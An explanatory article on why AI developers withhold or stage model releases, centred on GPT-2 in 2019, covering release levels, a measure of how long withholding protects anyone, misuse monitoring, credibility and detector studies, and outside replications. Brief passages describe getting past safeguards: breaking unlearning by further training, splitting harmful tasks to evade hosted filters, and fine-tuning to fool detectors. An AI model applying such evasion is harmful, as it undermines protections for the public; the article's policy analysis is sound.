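# AI models withheld or released in stages over fear of misuse, from GPT-2 to Claude Mythos

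## What withholding and staged release mean, and how to judge them

Since 2019, several AI companies have announced a new model and then kept some or all of it from the public because they feared people would misuse it. The first famous case was GPT-2, a text-writing model that OpenAI announced in February 2019 and did not release in full until that November. Other developers have since held back voice-imitation programs and, in 2026, models that are good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

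Withholding here means announcing or describing a model while denying the public access to its inner workings, its use, or one of its functions. A staged release makes a model more widely available in planned steps, with time between them to study the effects. Both rest on the claim that delaying a dangerous ability by a few months makes it less dangerous when it arrives. Whether that holds depends on what the developer kept back, from whom, and how soon those people could get the same thing elsewhere.

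### Weights, and why nobody can recall them

A trained model is a large file of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns a user's input into an answer. Anyone with a copy of the file and a powerful enough computer can run the model, and alter it, without asking its developer. If anyone can download the file, the model is called an open-weight model. Most open-weight models are not fully open source, because most developers who publish weights keep the training data and training code private, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out.

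The alternative is hosted access, in which the developer keeps the model file on its own servers and people send requests over the internet, through a web page or an API (a channel by which other programs can send requests). *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) explains the difference by treating a model as both information that people can copy and a tool that people can use. Hosted access lets people use the tool without giving them the information to copy. The developer can check who signs up, monitor their requests, close the accounts of people who break the rules, and withdraw an ability that turns out to do harm.

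Once other people have downloaded a model, its developer cannot recall their copies or force a repair onto them. Sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can delete the copies they host, which deters casual users, but anyone who kept the file can post it again. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls open release one-directional because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. This asymmetry is the main argument for starting with hosted access. If that proves too cautious, users have been delayed by some months, whereas a download that proves too risky cannot be withdrawn.

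The asymmetry extends to safeguards, the measures that stop a released model from serving a harmful request. Developers train models to refuse such requests and add classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers. On a hosted model, the classifiers run on the developer's machines, where users can't change them. An open-weight model's file includes only the results of the training, which don't hold up well if someone trains the model further. Tse and colleagues cite research in which further training on as few as ten unrelated examples broke the leading methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge. Only one skilled team has to do this, because it can then post the altered model for everyone else.

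The developer of a hosted model can stop a user's future use by closing their account, but cannot undo what the user has already done. Users do get past hosted safeguards, for example by splitting a harmful task into parts that look harmless.

Publishing everything except one essential piece can fail as a compromise between releasing a model and withholding it. Shevlane describes how researchers at Microsoft released a chatbot called DialoGPT but, because its answers were often offensive, left out the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could do nothing with it unless they found substitute code online, which gave them the whole chatbot.

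### The gradient of release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts the options for releasing a model into six levels, from closed to open, as follows.

| Level | What outsiders get | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | At most an announcement and selected samples | Google's image generator Imagen |
| Gradual or staged | More of the system at each step, over a set period | GPT-2 in 2019 |
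| Hosted | Use through a website or app | The image generator Midjourney |
| Cloud-based or API | Requests sent from the user's own programs, sometimes with custom training at a distance | GPT-3 at its first release |
| Downloadable | The weights, without some other parts such as the training data | Meta's language model OPT-175B |
| Fully open | Weights, data, code and documentation | BLOOM, from the BigScience research community |

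The "gradual or staged" level differs from the others in this list because it describes moving through them over time. Solaiman notes that GPT-2, for example, might count as downloadable today. A developer can also "gate" most of the levels, which means admitting only some people. Giving a restricted model or function only to vetted users is usually called trusted access. Gating works tolerably on a hosted model but is weak on a downloadable one, since an approved user can pass the file on.

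Asking whether a model is open or closed is therefore too crude, and *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) treats the choice as a false dichotomy. For misuse, though, the line between API access and download matters far more than any other on the gradient, because the developer can't cut off people who have downloaded the model. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) keeps the two-way split for a similar reason, while acknowledging that it is reductive.

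Developers stage a release along one of three lines, or mix them.

- **By size.** Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, describe how OpenAI built GPT-2 in four sizes and published the smallest first. Larger versions tend to perform better, so experience with a small one could inform the decision about the next. The weakness is that the small version and its documentation help outsiders to build the large one.
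- **By users.** The developer starts with a few chosen organisations and widens the circle. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends this for hosted models, where the developer can still update or shut down every running copy, and suggests a period of API access before any release of weights. Z.AI, a Chinese developer, followed roughly this order with its model GLM-5.3: vetted security partners came first, broader access and the API next, and the weights last.
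- **By function.** The developer releases the model but switches off one ability, or reserves it for a few users. Shevlane's example is a Google image service whose face recognition works only on a particular set of celebrities, and only for customers whom Google admits.

Staging by function works poorly for open weights, because anyone who has the weights can often train a missing ability back in. The partial exception is an ability the model never learned because the developer filtered the relevant material out of its training data. Tse and colleagues rate such filtering among the most durable defences available, although users can still give the model the missing information when they use it.

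### What a delay can achieve

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) describes the GPT-2 delay as an attempt to "buy time" to test the model for bias, prepare for misuse, and let society adapt. But a delay is useful only if someone makes use of the time or if it keeps others from misusing the model in the meantime.

The most direct benefit of delaying a model's release is preventing harm. During the delay, some people who would have misused the model lack the means to do so. They are mostly people of modest skill and resources. Bommasani and colleagues argue that states and other large actors could build a similar model themselves, and Solaiman and colleagues expected their delay to affect mainly the low and middle range of malicious actors.

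A delay can also give people time to finish a defense that will still protect them after the release, such as a detector for machine-written text or a fix for vulnerable software. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) compares this to computer security, where researchers who find a flaw keep it quiet until the affected company has had time to fix it. A defense protects people less if it is unfinished when the ability it guards against becomes available.

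Finally, a delay can produce evidence of how the model can be misused, or norms and procedures that other developers adopt. For example, OpenAI published a template of the legal agreement under which it had shared GPT-2 with outside researchers. Such results can be valuable even if the feared misuse was never likely. They are also the easiest benefit to claim, because almost any delay produces a document of some kind.

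### The basic measure

Call D the time from the first announcement of a model until its developer releases the feared function widely. Call E the time from the same announcement until outsiders can use a comparable model, meaning one from another source that does the feared task about as well. After D the developer itself supplies the ability, and after E somebody else does. So

$$\text{protection} \le \min(D, E).$$

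Suppose a company announces in January a model that writes unusually convincing fraudulent letters, and releases that function to everyone in October, so D is nine months. In July a competitor releases a model that writes such letters equally well, so E is six months. Withholding could have protected the public for at most six months, because for the last three people could get the same function elsewhere. The limit would have been nine months if the competitor had needed fourteen, and zero if an equal model had already been available in January.

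*Frontier AI Regulation* uses a similar quantity, the "time to proliferate" between an original model and a subsequent one. The closest formal treatment is a preprint by Commey (2026), *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, which gives each group of actors its own waiting time. A well-funded attacker might steal the weights, buy access through an intermediary, or train a copy on the original model's answers, and so gain the ability well before the public does. Small organisations trying to defend themselves often lack those routes. If attackers find substitutes faster than defenders, withholding gives attackers an advantage. Commey does not conclude that release is better, because casual wrongdoers may have no other route and would gain nearly the full ability on the day of release.

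For preparation the condition is stricter. Commey's model requires defenders to have their protection in place before attackers obtain a substitute and before the public release. Suppose that defenders need three months on average and attackers six, that both times are random (independent and exponentially distributed, as Commey assumes), and that the public release comes at nine months. With rates $\mu = 1/3$ and $\lambda = 1/6$ per month, the chance that the defence arrives in time is

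$$\frac{\mu}{\mu+\lambda}\left(1-e^{-9(\mu+\lambda)}\right) \approx 0.66.$$

Defenders who are twice as fast as attackers on average are still too late about one time in three. This figure assumes a simpler distribution of repair times than real repairs follow, so it only illustrates how much margin a head start needs.

E also depends partly on the decision to withhold. A dramatic announcement may shorten E by spurring others to copy the model, although restraint may lengthen it by persuading other laboratories to wait. Solaiman and colleagues observed that the effect of one laboratory's publication decision often depends on what the others decide. The belief that somebody else will release the model anyway can therefore become true because everyone acts on it.

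### Which function, and which kind of rival

Both dates have to refer to the feared function. If a company opens its model to everyone in March but keeps that function closed until October, D ends in October and is nine months long. If safeguards in the October version block the feared use, D continues past October.

The same care applies to E. A rival may match the withheld model on general tests but do poorly at the task that caused the worry, while a narrow, cheap model may match it only on that task. Commey notes that a model can be an adequate substitute for finding software vulnerabilities but not for breaking into a network unaided. General comparisons therefore give only a rough idea of E. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by less than a year on prominent benchmarks, but the gap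 on any particular dangerous task could be shorter or longer.

How the rival is released also matters. A hosted rival with safeguards gives honest users the ability at once, while a would-be criminal still has to get past refusals and screening and risk losing the account. An open-weight rival largely removes those obstacles, leaving the cost of running it, which can be considerable. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors, because serving and retraining them takes a good deal of computing power and expertise.

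So E needs two figures. Suppose the competitor's July model in the invented case is hosted and well guarded, and a comparable open-weight model appears only after fourteen months. The delay then protected the public for at most six months against a fraudster who can defeat the competitor's safeguards, and perhaps for the full nine months, until the developer's own release, against one who cannot.

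### Reading the absence of misuse

Even with good dates, min(D, E) is only an upper limit on how long the delay protected anyone. The evidence on whether there was anything to protect against is nearly always poor. If nobody observes misuse during a delay, the delay may have worked, it may have been needless because nobody was going to misuse the model, or misuse may have happened unnoticed. Solaiman and colleagues monitored public forums for signs of GPT-2 misuse and found some discussion of it but no direct instance. They warned that this did not rule out misuse by states or other skilled groups.

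Events after the ability becomes available are more informative. If a comparable open-weight model circulates for a year and the feared harm does not follow, the fear was probably exaggerated, at least for models of that strength. A defender of the delay can still reply that filters and public wariness built up in the meantime prevented the harm. That reply would be stronger with specific evidence, such as a repair that was in place before min(D, E) ran out and a record of attacks it stopped.

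Most accounts of what a developer feared, and of how it used the delay, come from the developer, which has a stake in how it is seen. A company that declares its model too dangerous to release looks responsible and also advertises how powerful the model is. Hosted access gives the developer revenue as well as control, and Shevlane notes that both commercial and safety motives lay behind OpenAI's decision to offer GPT-3 that way. Bommasani and colleagues add that developers who choose the early users themselves invite charges of favouritism and of managing public perception, and that testers may fear losing access if they publish unflattering results. They propose that a neutral board choose the early users instead.

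Advocates of openness have interests too. Solaiman wrote the gradient paper at Hugging Face, whose business is built around shared models, and Z.AI co-wrote the framework that presents Z.AI's GLM-5.3 release as an example. A developer's statements are good evidence of when it released a model and what it claimed to fear, but any claim that the delay did some good needs support from someone with less at stake. Such support is scarce. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, outside assessments of whether developers keep to their own safety frameworks remain limited, and no standard external audit exists.

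## GPT-2 in 2019: what OpenAI held back and what it learned

GPT-2 is a program that continues a piece of text by repeatedly predicting a likely next word and adding it. OpenAI, then a non-profit research laboratory in San Francisco, trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages, found through links that Reddit users had posted and others had upvoted. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters (values adjusted during training), more than ten times as many as its predecessor, GPT.

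GPT-2 could keep a story going for a page or more. Shevlane's *Artefacts of Intelligence* reproduces the best-known sample, in which the model continued a report about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes by inventing a biologist from the University of La Paz who had found them. GPT-2 also wrote about fires burning under water, repeated itself and wandered off the subject. OpenAI estimated in *Better language models and their implications*, its post announcing the model on 14 February 2019, that about half the samples were reasonable on subjects the training data covered well, and fewer on technical ones. Anyone who wanted one good fake article would have to generate several and pick the best.

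### What OpenAI announced

OpenAI listed four malicious uses it could imagine for such models: writing misleading news articles, impersonating people online, automating abusive or faked posts on social media, and automating spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money). People were already producing such content by hand, and OpenAI worried that the models would make it cheap enough to produce on a much larger scale.

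OpenAI kept back the larger versions of GPT-2, the training data and the training code. It published a much smaller version, the code for producing text with it, and a technical paper, and called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure". It didn't claim to be sure the decision was right. It knew that some other researchers could reproduce the model, and hoped only to limit how many would do so at first and to give the field time to discuss when to publish. It promised to discuss the question publicly again in six months.

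The phrase "too dangerous to release", which many people remember as OpenAI's description of GPT-2, does not appear in the company's February post or in its August and November posts releasing larger versions. It comes from headlines such as TechRadar's *AI news-writing system deemed too dangerous to release*. According to The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator*, OpenAI had briefed selected journalists by email before the announcement, and about half of that email dealt with the ethics of releasing AI models in general. OpenAI later explained that it had meant only that it wasn't certain the model was safe, not that it knew the model was dangerous. The Next Web still held OpenAI partly responsible for the confusion, because the email had mixed two different stories. In April 2026, The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* still attributed the phrase to OpenAI in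 quotation marks. Someone at the company may have said it in conversation, but OpenAI's written claim was much weaker.

In early 2025, OpenAI gave a different account of its reasons. It wrote that it had treated GPT-2 more cautiously than the model's apparent power warranted, and linked this to an old belief that human-level AI would arrive in one sudden jump that a laboratory should practise for. Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* that Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release and had since left the company, called this a rewriting of history. Brundage wrote that none of the reasoning had assumed a sudden jump and that OpenAI had released the model in increments, sharing lessons at each step.

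The 2019 post mostly supports Brundage's account. It treats GPT-2 partly as a rehearsal, since OpenAI hoped the experiment would serve as a case study for later decisions, but the harms it lists are spam, fakery and abuse, and its argument doesn't depend on a sudden leap. Brundage also describes the increments accurately, although OpenAI planned them after the announcement. In February 2019 it promised only a discussion, and it first wrote of a "staged release" in an update that May.

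### Four releases in nine months

Solaiman and colleagues set out the chronology in their report on GPT-2, which OpenAI updated for the final release. The original parameter counts were slightly wrong, according to a note in OpenAI's *gpt-2* code repository, so older articles give different sizes for the same models.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters | Count first announced | What OpenAI published alongside |
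|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 117 million | Technical paper, code for producing text |
| May | 355 million | 345 million | Sample outputs from all four versions, part of the training data, a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | 762 million | First version of the report, template for sharing a model with partners |
| November | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector, updated report |

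OpenAI held back the full model for nine months, but for some uses the delay was much shorter. Solaiman and colleagues cite research by David Adelani and others, who fine-tuned the smallest version, public since February, by training it further on a narrower set of texts. It then wrote fake Yelp and Amazon reviews that people found convincing. Withholding the larger versions therefore didn't keep the ability to fake reviews from anyone who could fine-tune a small one.

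OpenAI hoped to learn from how people used each version before it released the next. Shevlane describes this arrangement as a feedback loop. But OpenAI had no record of what people wrote with the copies they downloaded, so it had to look for outside evidence of misuse.

### Looking for misuse

OpenAI sorted the people who might misuse GPT-2 into three tiers by skill and resources. The lowest tier had little of either, and included people like the internet trolls who goaded Microsoft's Twitter chatbot Tay into posting offensive messages. The middle tier could program well enough to build a malicious product, such as a tool for posting spam. The top tier consisted of advanced persistent threats, the security term for highly skilled, well-funded groups with long-term aims, often working for a state.

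To study people who might misuse GPT-2, OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate campaigns. It also consulted security experts and officials in defence and intelligence. It treated online discussion as an early sign that someone might be building something, because it assumed that people who plan to build a tool ask about it first.

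The forum users who discussed misusing GPT-2 showed little understanding of machine learning, and their discussions had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the interest to press coverage of the original announcement. If they are right, the warning about misuse drew the attention of some people who were interested in misusing the model but lacked the skill to do it.

OpenAI found that programmers, a more capable group of users, had connected GPT-2 to Reddit and the chat service Discord and had shared the code openly. These tools had harmless uses, but malicious groups also organise on such forums. OpenAI judged that turning the tools into a complete malicious product would be slow, partly because a person still had to check GPT-2's output to get consistently convincing messages. By November OpenAI had seen people discuss spam and phishing but had found no code or documentation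 for either, and it concluded that the lower tiers were a less immediate threat than it had thought. It expected that to change if somebody built an easy public service for producing text in bulk, because unskilled users could then do what had previously required a programmer.

OpenAI learned very little about the top tier. It knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models, but such groups work in secret, and OpenAI admitted that it couldn't devote significant resources to tracking them.

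The monitoring is only limited evidence about the full model, because until August the largest version that the forum users could download had 355 million parameters, less than a quarter of the full size. The lack of visible harm is some evidence of their skill and interest, but not of what they would have done with a version that needed less checking. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes an essay by Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director in 2019. Clark thought that well-founded forecasts of harm do come true eventually, but that forecasters have a poor record of predicting when, on what scale and how severely.

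### Sharing the withheld versions

In May OpenAI began to share the two largest versions privately with outside researchers, and by August it had four partners. Cornell University studied whether readers believed GPT-2's text. The Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism at the Middlebury Institute studied how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon worked on tests for social bias, and the University of Texas at Austin examined whether software could still detect GPT-2's text after the model was fine-tuned.

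OpenAI gave its partners a copy of the model under a legal agreement, access to an interface that produced text on request, or both. The agreement allowed research on approved subjects and forbade passing the model on or using it commercially. Partners reported to OpenAI every four weeks and had to submit any manuscript 30 days before sending it to a publisher. They could publish only with written approval, which OpenAI could refuse on safety grounds alone. The agreement tightly capped OpenAI's liability but left the partner's unlimited.

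These terms protected an unreleased model reasonably well, but the outside evidence was not fully independent because OpenAI picked the partners and could stop them from publishing, though only for one kind of reason. The method also scaled badly. Solaiman and colleagues report that each agreement took detailed negotiation and that each added partner raised the chance of a leak or a hack. They suggest vetting researchers once and giving them several models on the same terms, much as geneticists share sensitive data.

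The Middlebury researchers, Alex Newhouse, Jason Blazakis and Kris McGuffie, tested whether an extremist group could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. They collected manifestos, speeches and other writings from four ideologies (white supremacism, Marxism-Leninism, anarchism and jihadist Islamism) and fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-2 on each set. They gave every copy the same opening, "The greatest danger facing the world today is", and lengthened the text by using the last sentence of each output as the next prompt, three times in a row. They generated about 50 texts this way from each copy.

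The copies took up the vocabulary and themes of their sources. Since nobody has a good way to score ideology, the researchers counted each copy's most distinctive words and had a program sort the texts by topic. The texts fell into fairly clear ideological groups. In one lapse, the white supremacist copy produced several lines attacking Christianity, apparently because one of its sources repeats arguments against Christianity to rebut them. The study showed that GPT-2 could imitate extremist writing at length, but not whether such text would recruit anyone. The researchers had planned, but not yet run, a survey to test whether experts and ordinary readers could tell the generated text from the real thing.

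### How convincing readers found the text

Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain of Politiwatch ran the credibility studies. In their earlier work, they gave GPT-2 the first paragraph or two of a real *New York Times* article and had each of the three largest versions continue it 20 times. A person then chose the three or four most readable continuations from each version, and survey participants judged whether these were credible. About 66% found the selected texts from the 355M version credible, compared with around 75% for the 774M and 1.5B versions, which was statistically similar to the rating of real *Times* articles. In its August post, OpenAI also reported that 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's samples credible, against 83% for real articles.

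Hand-picked samples are suitable for judging the threat from a small propaganda office whose staff use GPT-2 to write drafts and post the best ones. They are a poor guide to an automated operation that posts whatever the model produces. Hand-picking also hides differences between models, because someone can find a few good texts from even a weak model by looking through enough bad ones. Among the hand-picked samples, a text from the 774M version had scored higher than both the real article and the texts from the 1.5B version.

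Kreps and McCain therefore ran a follow-up study without human selection. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three versions, all starting from the first sentence of a *Times* article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. A program removed advertisements and similar unwanted text. The researchers recruited 200 people per version through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and gave each person a different story. Participants rated how believable, accurate and clear the story was, each on a scale from 1 to 4. The researchers added the three ratings and rescaled the total to run from 1 to 10.

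| Version | Mean credibility, 1 to 10 | People (of 200) who gave full marks on all three questions |
|---|---|---|
| 355M | 6.07 | not reported |
| 774M | 6.72 | 14 |
| 1.5B | 6.91 | 19 |

The 355M version did significantly worse than the 774M and 1.5B versions. The gap between those two was not statistically significant, though Kreps and McCain presumed it would be with more participants. On the original four-point questions, the average answer rose from about 2.7 for the 355M version to just under 3 for the 1.5B version. The largest version's advantage lay mostly in its best stories, so the similar averages are less reassuring about propagandists who select stories than about spammers who don't.

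The written comments were perhaps more worrying than the scores. Many participants noticed errors or missing sources but still rated the story as credible because it seemed like something that would happen. Several suspected "fake news", but no one suggested that a machine had written it. Accuracy varied more between the versions than believability did, but believability mattered more to the overall judgement, which helps explain why a much larger model gained so little credibility. These findings come from one news story about a remote event, and the follow-up compared the versions only with each other, not with a human-written article.

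### Detecting machine-written text

If software could reliably spot GPT-2's writing, websites could filter it, and releasing the model would be less risky. OpenAI began with a simple detector based on which words and word pairs a text contains. It tested the detector on equal numbers of GPT-2 texts and real web pages, so guessing would score 50%. Accuracy fell from 88% on text from the smallest version to 74% on text from the largest.

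The results depended heavily on how the user drew words from the model. At each step, GPT-2 gives a probability to every possible next word. A program can draw from all of them, from only the 40 most probable, or, in nucleus sampling, from the smallest group whose probabilities add up to a chosen total. Drawing from only the 40 most probable words made the text much easier for the simple detector to identify. The detector's accuracy then ranged from 97% for the smallest version of GPT-2 to 93% for the largest.

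For the November release, OpenAI built a stronger detector from RoBERTa, a language model designed to analyse text rather than write it. It identified text from the 1.5B version with about 95% accuracy. But when OpenAI trained such a detector only on text in which each word was sampled from the 40 most probable, it did no better than guessing on text sampled from all possible words. Training on text generated with nucleus sampling largely solved that problem. Short texts were a harder problem, because accuracy passed 90% only at about 70 English words, and many reviews and social media posts are shorter.

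Fine-tuning a model could also make its output harder to detect. OpenAI tested a detection method that uses GPT-2 to calculate how probable a text is, and found it 83% to 85% accurate on output from models that had not been fine-tuned. When the researchers fine-tuned the model generating the text on Amazon reviews but left the one detecting it unchanged, accuracy dropped to 76%. The Middlebury group saw a steeper fall with GROVER, a model built by researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington to write and detect fake news. GROVER missed most of the extremist texts generated by fine-tuned models, though it labelled nearly all the human-written ones correctly.

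Newhouse and colleagues still found some use in this. They argued that if the detector almost never flags human writing, even one or two flagged texts in a hundred from the same network would justify suspicion. But a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts would flag about one text in a hundred even from a network where people wrote everything, and their trial was too small to show that the true false-alarm rate is well below 1%.

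False alarms also make 95% accuracy too low for a website. Suppose a site receives a million messages, 10,000 of them written by a machine, and its detector classifies both kinds correctly 95% of the time. It catches 9,500 of the machine's messages but also flags 49,500 written by people, so about five in six of its flags are wrong. At 99.9% accuracy, it would catch 9,990 and wrongly flag 990. OpenAI thought a working system would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate.

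People did not do well at spotting machine-written text without help either. Solaiman and colleagues cite an experiment in which GLTR, a tool that highlights how predictable each word in a text is, raised untrained readers' accuracy from 54% to 72%. They also cite work by Daphne Ippolito and others, who found that restricting a model to its most probable words makes its text harder for people to recognise but easier for software, so someone trying to fool both has to compromise.

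OpenAI concluded that websites would have to rely on more than the text itself, such as how fast an account writes, how many accounts share an internet address, and who is connected to whom. Large platforms already used these signals against human spammers. The nine months produced a research tool and a better understanding of the problem, but no finished defence. OpenAI published the stronger detector even though anyone could use it to check whether their own text would escape detection.

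### From findings to release decisions

When OpenAI released the 355M version in May, it said it had considered factors including how easily different users could generate coherent text with each model size, how much human work that took, what misuse it had seen or could infer, how much demand there was for good uses, and how soon others would publish something similar. It thought many others could already train a model equal to the 355M version, which it judged riskier than the smallest version but much less risky than the full model.

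In August, OpenAI wrote that the credibility research had made it more cautious about releasing language models, and that detection was difficult. It released the 774M version in the same post. It planned to publish the full model a few months later, unless a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774M version changed its mind.

By November, Middlebury had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2, but OpenAI did not change its plan. It gave more weight to the credibility scores, writing that the small rise from 6.72 to 6.91 made it more inclined to release the full model. Comparing a model with what is already public is a sensible way to estimate the extra harm, but a developer who looks only at the latest step can reach almost any level of harm through a series of small ones. The larger rise, from 6.07 to 6.72, had come with the 774M version, and Kreps and McCain reported it in October,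 two months after OpenAI had released that model.

Other reasons for the release had little to do with measured risk. OpenAI had seen people use GPT-2 to complete computer code, correct grammar and write fiction, and expected a larger version to lead to more of these uses. It also wanted to give other developers an example of a completed staged release, so it kept to its schedule even though others had released larger language models since August.

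The absence of visible misuse clearly helped the case for release, but OpenAI never said in advance what result would have stopped one, so it is hard to know how much any single finding counted. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that they found it difficult to weigh harms against benefits before publication, and call for better ways to do so.

OpenAI also acknowledged that withholding the model would work only for a limited time, since a motivated group could build the full version from what the company had already published. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Before the announcement, OpenAI did not know whether or how quickly other laboratories would publish similar systems, and afterwards it could still learn little about their progress.

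## How soon others matched GPT-2, and the dispute over the delay

OpenAI took nine months to release GPT-2 in full, but for the last two months anyone could download a replica of the same size and similar quality. Two Brown University students posted it in late August 2019, just over six months after OpenAI's announcement. By then other groups had trained models as large or larger, and most had not released the weights.

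### The comparable models of 2019

| Model | Builder | Month in 2019 | Parameters, largest version | Could anyone download the largest version? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grover | University of Washington and Allen Institute for AI | May | 1.5 billion | No, only approved researchers |
| Copy of GPT-2 | Connor Leahy, a student in Munich | June | 1.5 billion | No |
| Megatron-LM | Nvidia | August | 8.3 billion | Apparently not |
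| OpenGPT-2 | Brown University | August | 1.5 billion | Yes |
| CTRL | Salesforce | September | 1.63 billion | Yes |

Grover was the first of these, and for fake news it was arguably a greater worry than GPT-2. *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) describes a model with the same design as GPT-2 but trained on 120 gigabytes of news articles. Given a website, a date and a headline, Grover writes a matching article, whereas GPT-2 only continues the text it receives. The researchers paid workers to rate the trustworthiness of 100 articles of each kind. Articles from real propaganda sites averaged 2.19 out of 3, and Grover's rewritten versions averaged 2.42. Grover did less well at imitating reputable news. Training the largest version took two weeks and about $25,000 of computing, and collecting the data cost another $10,000.

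The Grover team then staged its own release. Rowan Zellers wrote in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover* (2019) that the team had published the code and the smaller weights, and had given the largest version to more than 30 research teams that applied for it. In August, according to OpenAI, the start-up AI21 Labs likewise released only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator HAIM, and pointed out that this was the same size as the public versions of Grover and GPT-2.

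Nvidia's model was more than five times the size of GPT-2. *Megatron-LM* (2019) focuses mainly on the engineering, which got around the memory limits of a single graphics processor by splitting the model across several. Nvidia used 512 processors for the training. The model also beat the previous best results on two standard language tests. Nvidia doesn't seem to have published the weights at the time, because *CTRL* (September 2019) calls Salesforce's 1.63-billion-parameter model the largest publicly released language model to date, which would have been false if people could download Nvidia's. Salesforce's model lets users choose the type and subject of the text through "control codes". The company arranged an outside review before the release and set up an email address for discussing machine-written text, but it did not hold the weights back.

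### Why Connor Leahy kept his copy private

Leahy, an undergraduate in computer science at the Technical University of Munich, nearly published a full-sized model two months before the Brown students did. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, posted in June, he estimated he had spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 on the project. The expensive part was time on Google's specialised chips, which the company gave him free through a programme for researchers. He promised to publish the weights on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to.

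Leahy changed his mind within a week. *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, quotes his account. Jack Clark and two colleagues from OpenAI talked with him for an hour, and he was impressed but still inclined to publish. Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, then persuaded him with an argument that didn't depend on GPT-2 being dangerous. Shlegeris argued that someone would eventually build a dangerous model, and that researchers needed to have settled habits of caution before then. If they lost credit or faced ridicule whenever they delayed a release, they would learn to hurry. Leahy concluded that researchers should respect each other's safety concerns even when the concerns turn out to be mistaken, though he still stood by most of his original case for publishing.

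Leahy's copy also turned out to be poor. Researchers compare such models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word. Lower is better, and a perplexity of 10 is roughly equivalent to choosing among ten equally likely words. His *Addendum* gave these figures for three standard collections of text.

| Test | GPT-2 | Leahy's copy |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText2 | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA | 8.63 | 109.47 |
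| PTB | 36.51 | 202.29 |

Leahy doubted that his model was even as dangerous as the smallest GPT-2, which had been public since February. He kept it private anyway, because someone might save computing time by starting from it to train a better one, and because publishing it would undermine his argument. One LessWrong commenter called the gesture purely symbolic, which seems right as far as protection goes. Leahy's decision is also weak evidence that the norm worked, because he had little to lose by withholding a model worse than what people could already download.

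### The copy from Brown

*OpenGPT-2* describes how Aaron Gokaslan, Vanya Cohen and colleagues reproduced the full GPT-2 from what others had published. Gokaslan and Cohen were master's students with no experience of language modelling. The group must have posted this account between 20 August, when OpenAI released the 774M version it mentions, and 29 August, when a journalist quoted Cohen about it.

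OpenAI had withheld its training code, so the students used Grover's. They modified it to train a model on plain text, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2, and kept nearly all of the Grover team's settings. The Grover team had withheld the weights of its largest model but published its code, and within about three months that code helped end OpenAI's delay.

OpenAI had also withheld its training data, but had explained that the web pages came from links on Reddit. The students took an existing archive of Reddit posts and collected the links with more than three upvotes. They removed Wikipedia pages, which many tests use, extracted the text, kept only English, and discarded near-duplicates and very short documents. They had to guess at some of this because OpenAI had said little about how it cleaned the data, and they tried and failed to reach its researchers for details. A sample of the original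 data later showed that OpenAI had kept shorter documents than the students had. To split text into the units that the model processes, the students used a tool that OpenAI had published with the small versions of GPT-2.

Google provided the computing, as it had for Leahy. It was worth about $50,000 at cloud prices. The students reported perplexities similar to GPT-2's on most of the datasets they tested. They published the weights and a web page where anyone could generate text. Days earlier, OpenAI had written that nobody had publicly released a model of this size.

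### How close the match was

OpenAI released the full GPT-2 nine months after announcing it, but outsiders could download a comparable model after a little over six months. Withholding the full model therefore protected the public for about six months at most.

That figure holds only if OpenGPT-2 was comparable to GPT-2. It had as many parameters, but so did Leahy's copy, which was far worse. The similar perplexities are better evidence, although they measure how well a model predicts text, not whether readers believe what it writes. Gokaslan and colleagues did not test OpenGPT-2's text on readers. But in the credibility study that OpenAI's partners ran, readers rated the 774M and 1.5B versions of GPT-2 almost equally, so a slightly worse copy would probably have been good enough for a propagandist.

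The same result means that OpenAI was withholding only a small improvement once it had released the 774M version, a few days before the Brown copy appeared. This weakens the common criticism that the copy made the rest of OpenAI's delay pointless.

E would have been shorter if the other groups had published everything they had. The Grover team could have released its largest model in June, about four months after OpenAI's announcement, and that model was at least as suitable as GPT-2 for generating fake news. The team's restraint may have added two months to the protection, but a delay that depends on other groups' restraint lasts only until one capable group decides to publish.

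### Was it too easy to copy?

On 15 February, the day after OpenAI announced GPT-2, Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that academic language researchers had reacted mostly negatively. They complained that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to attract press coverage.

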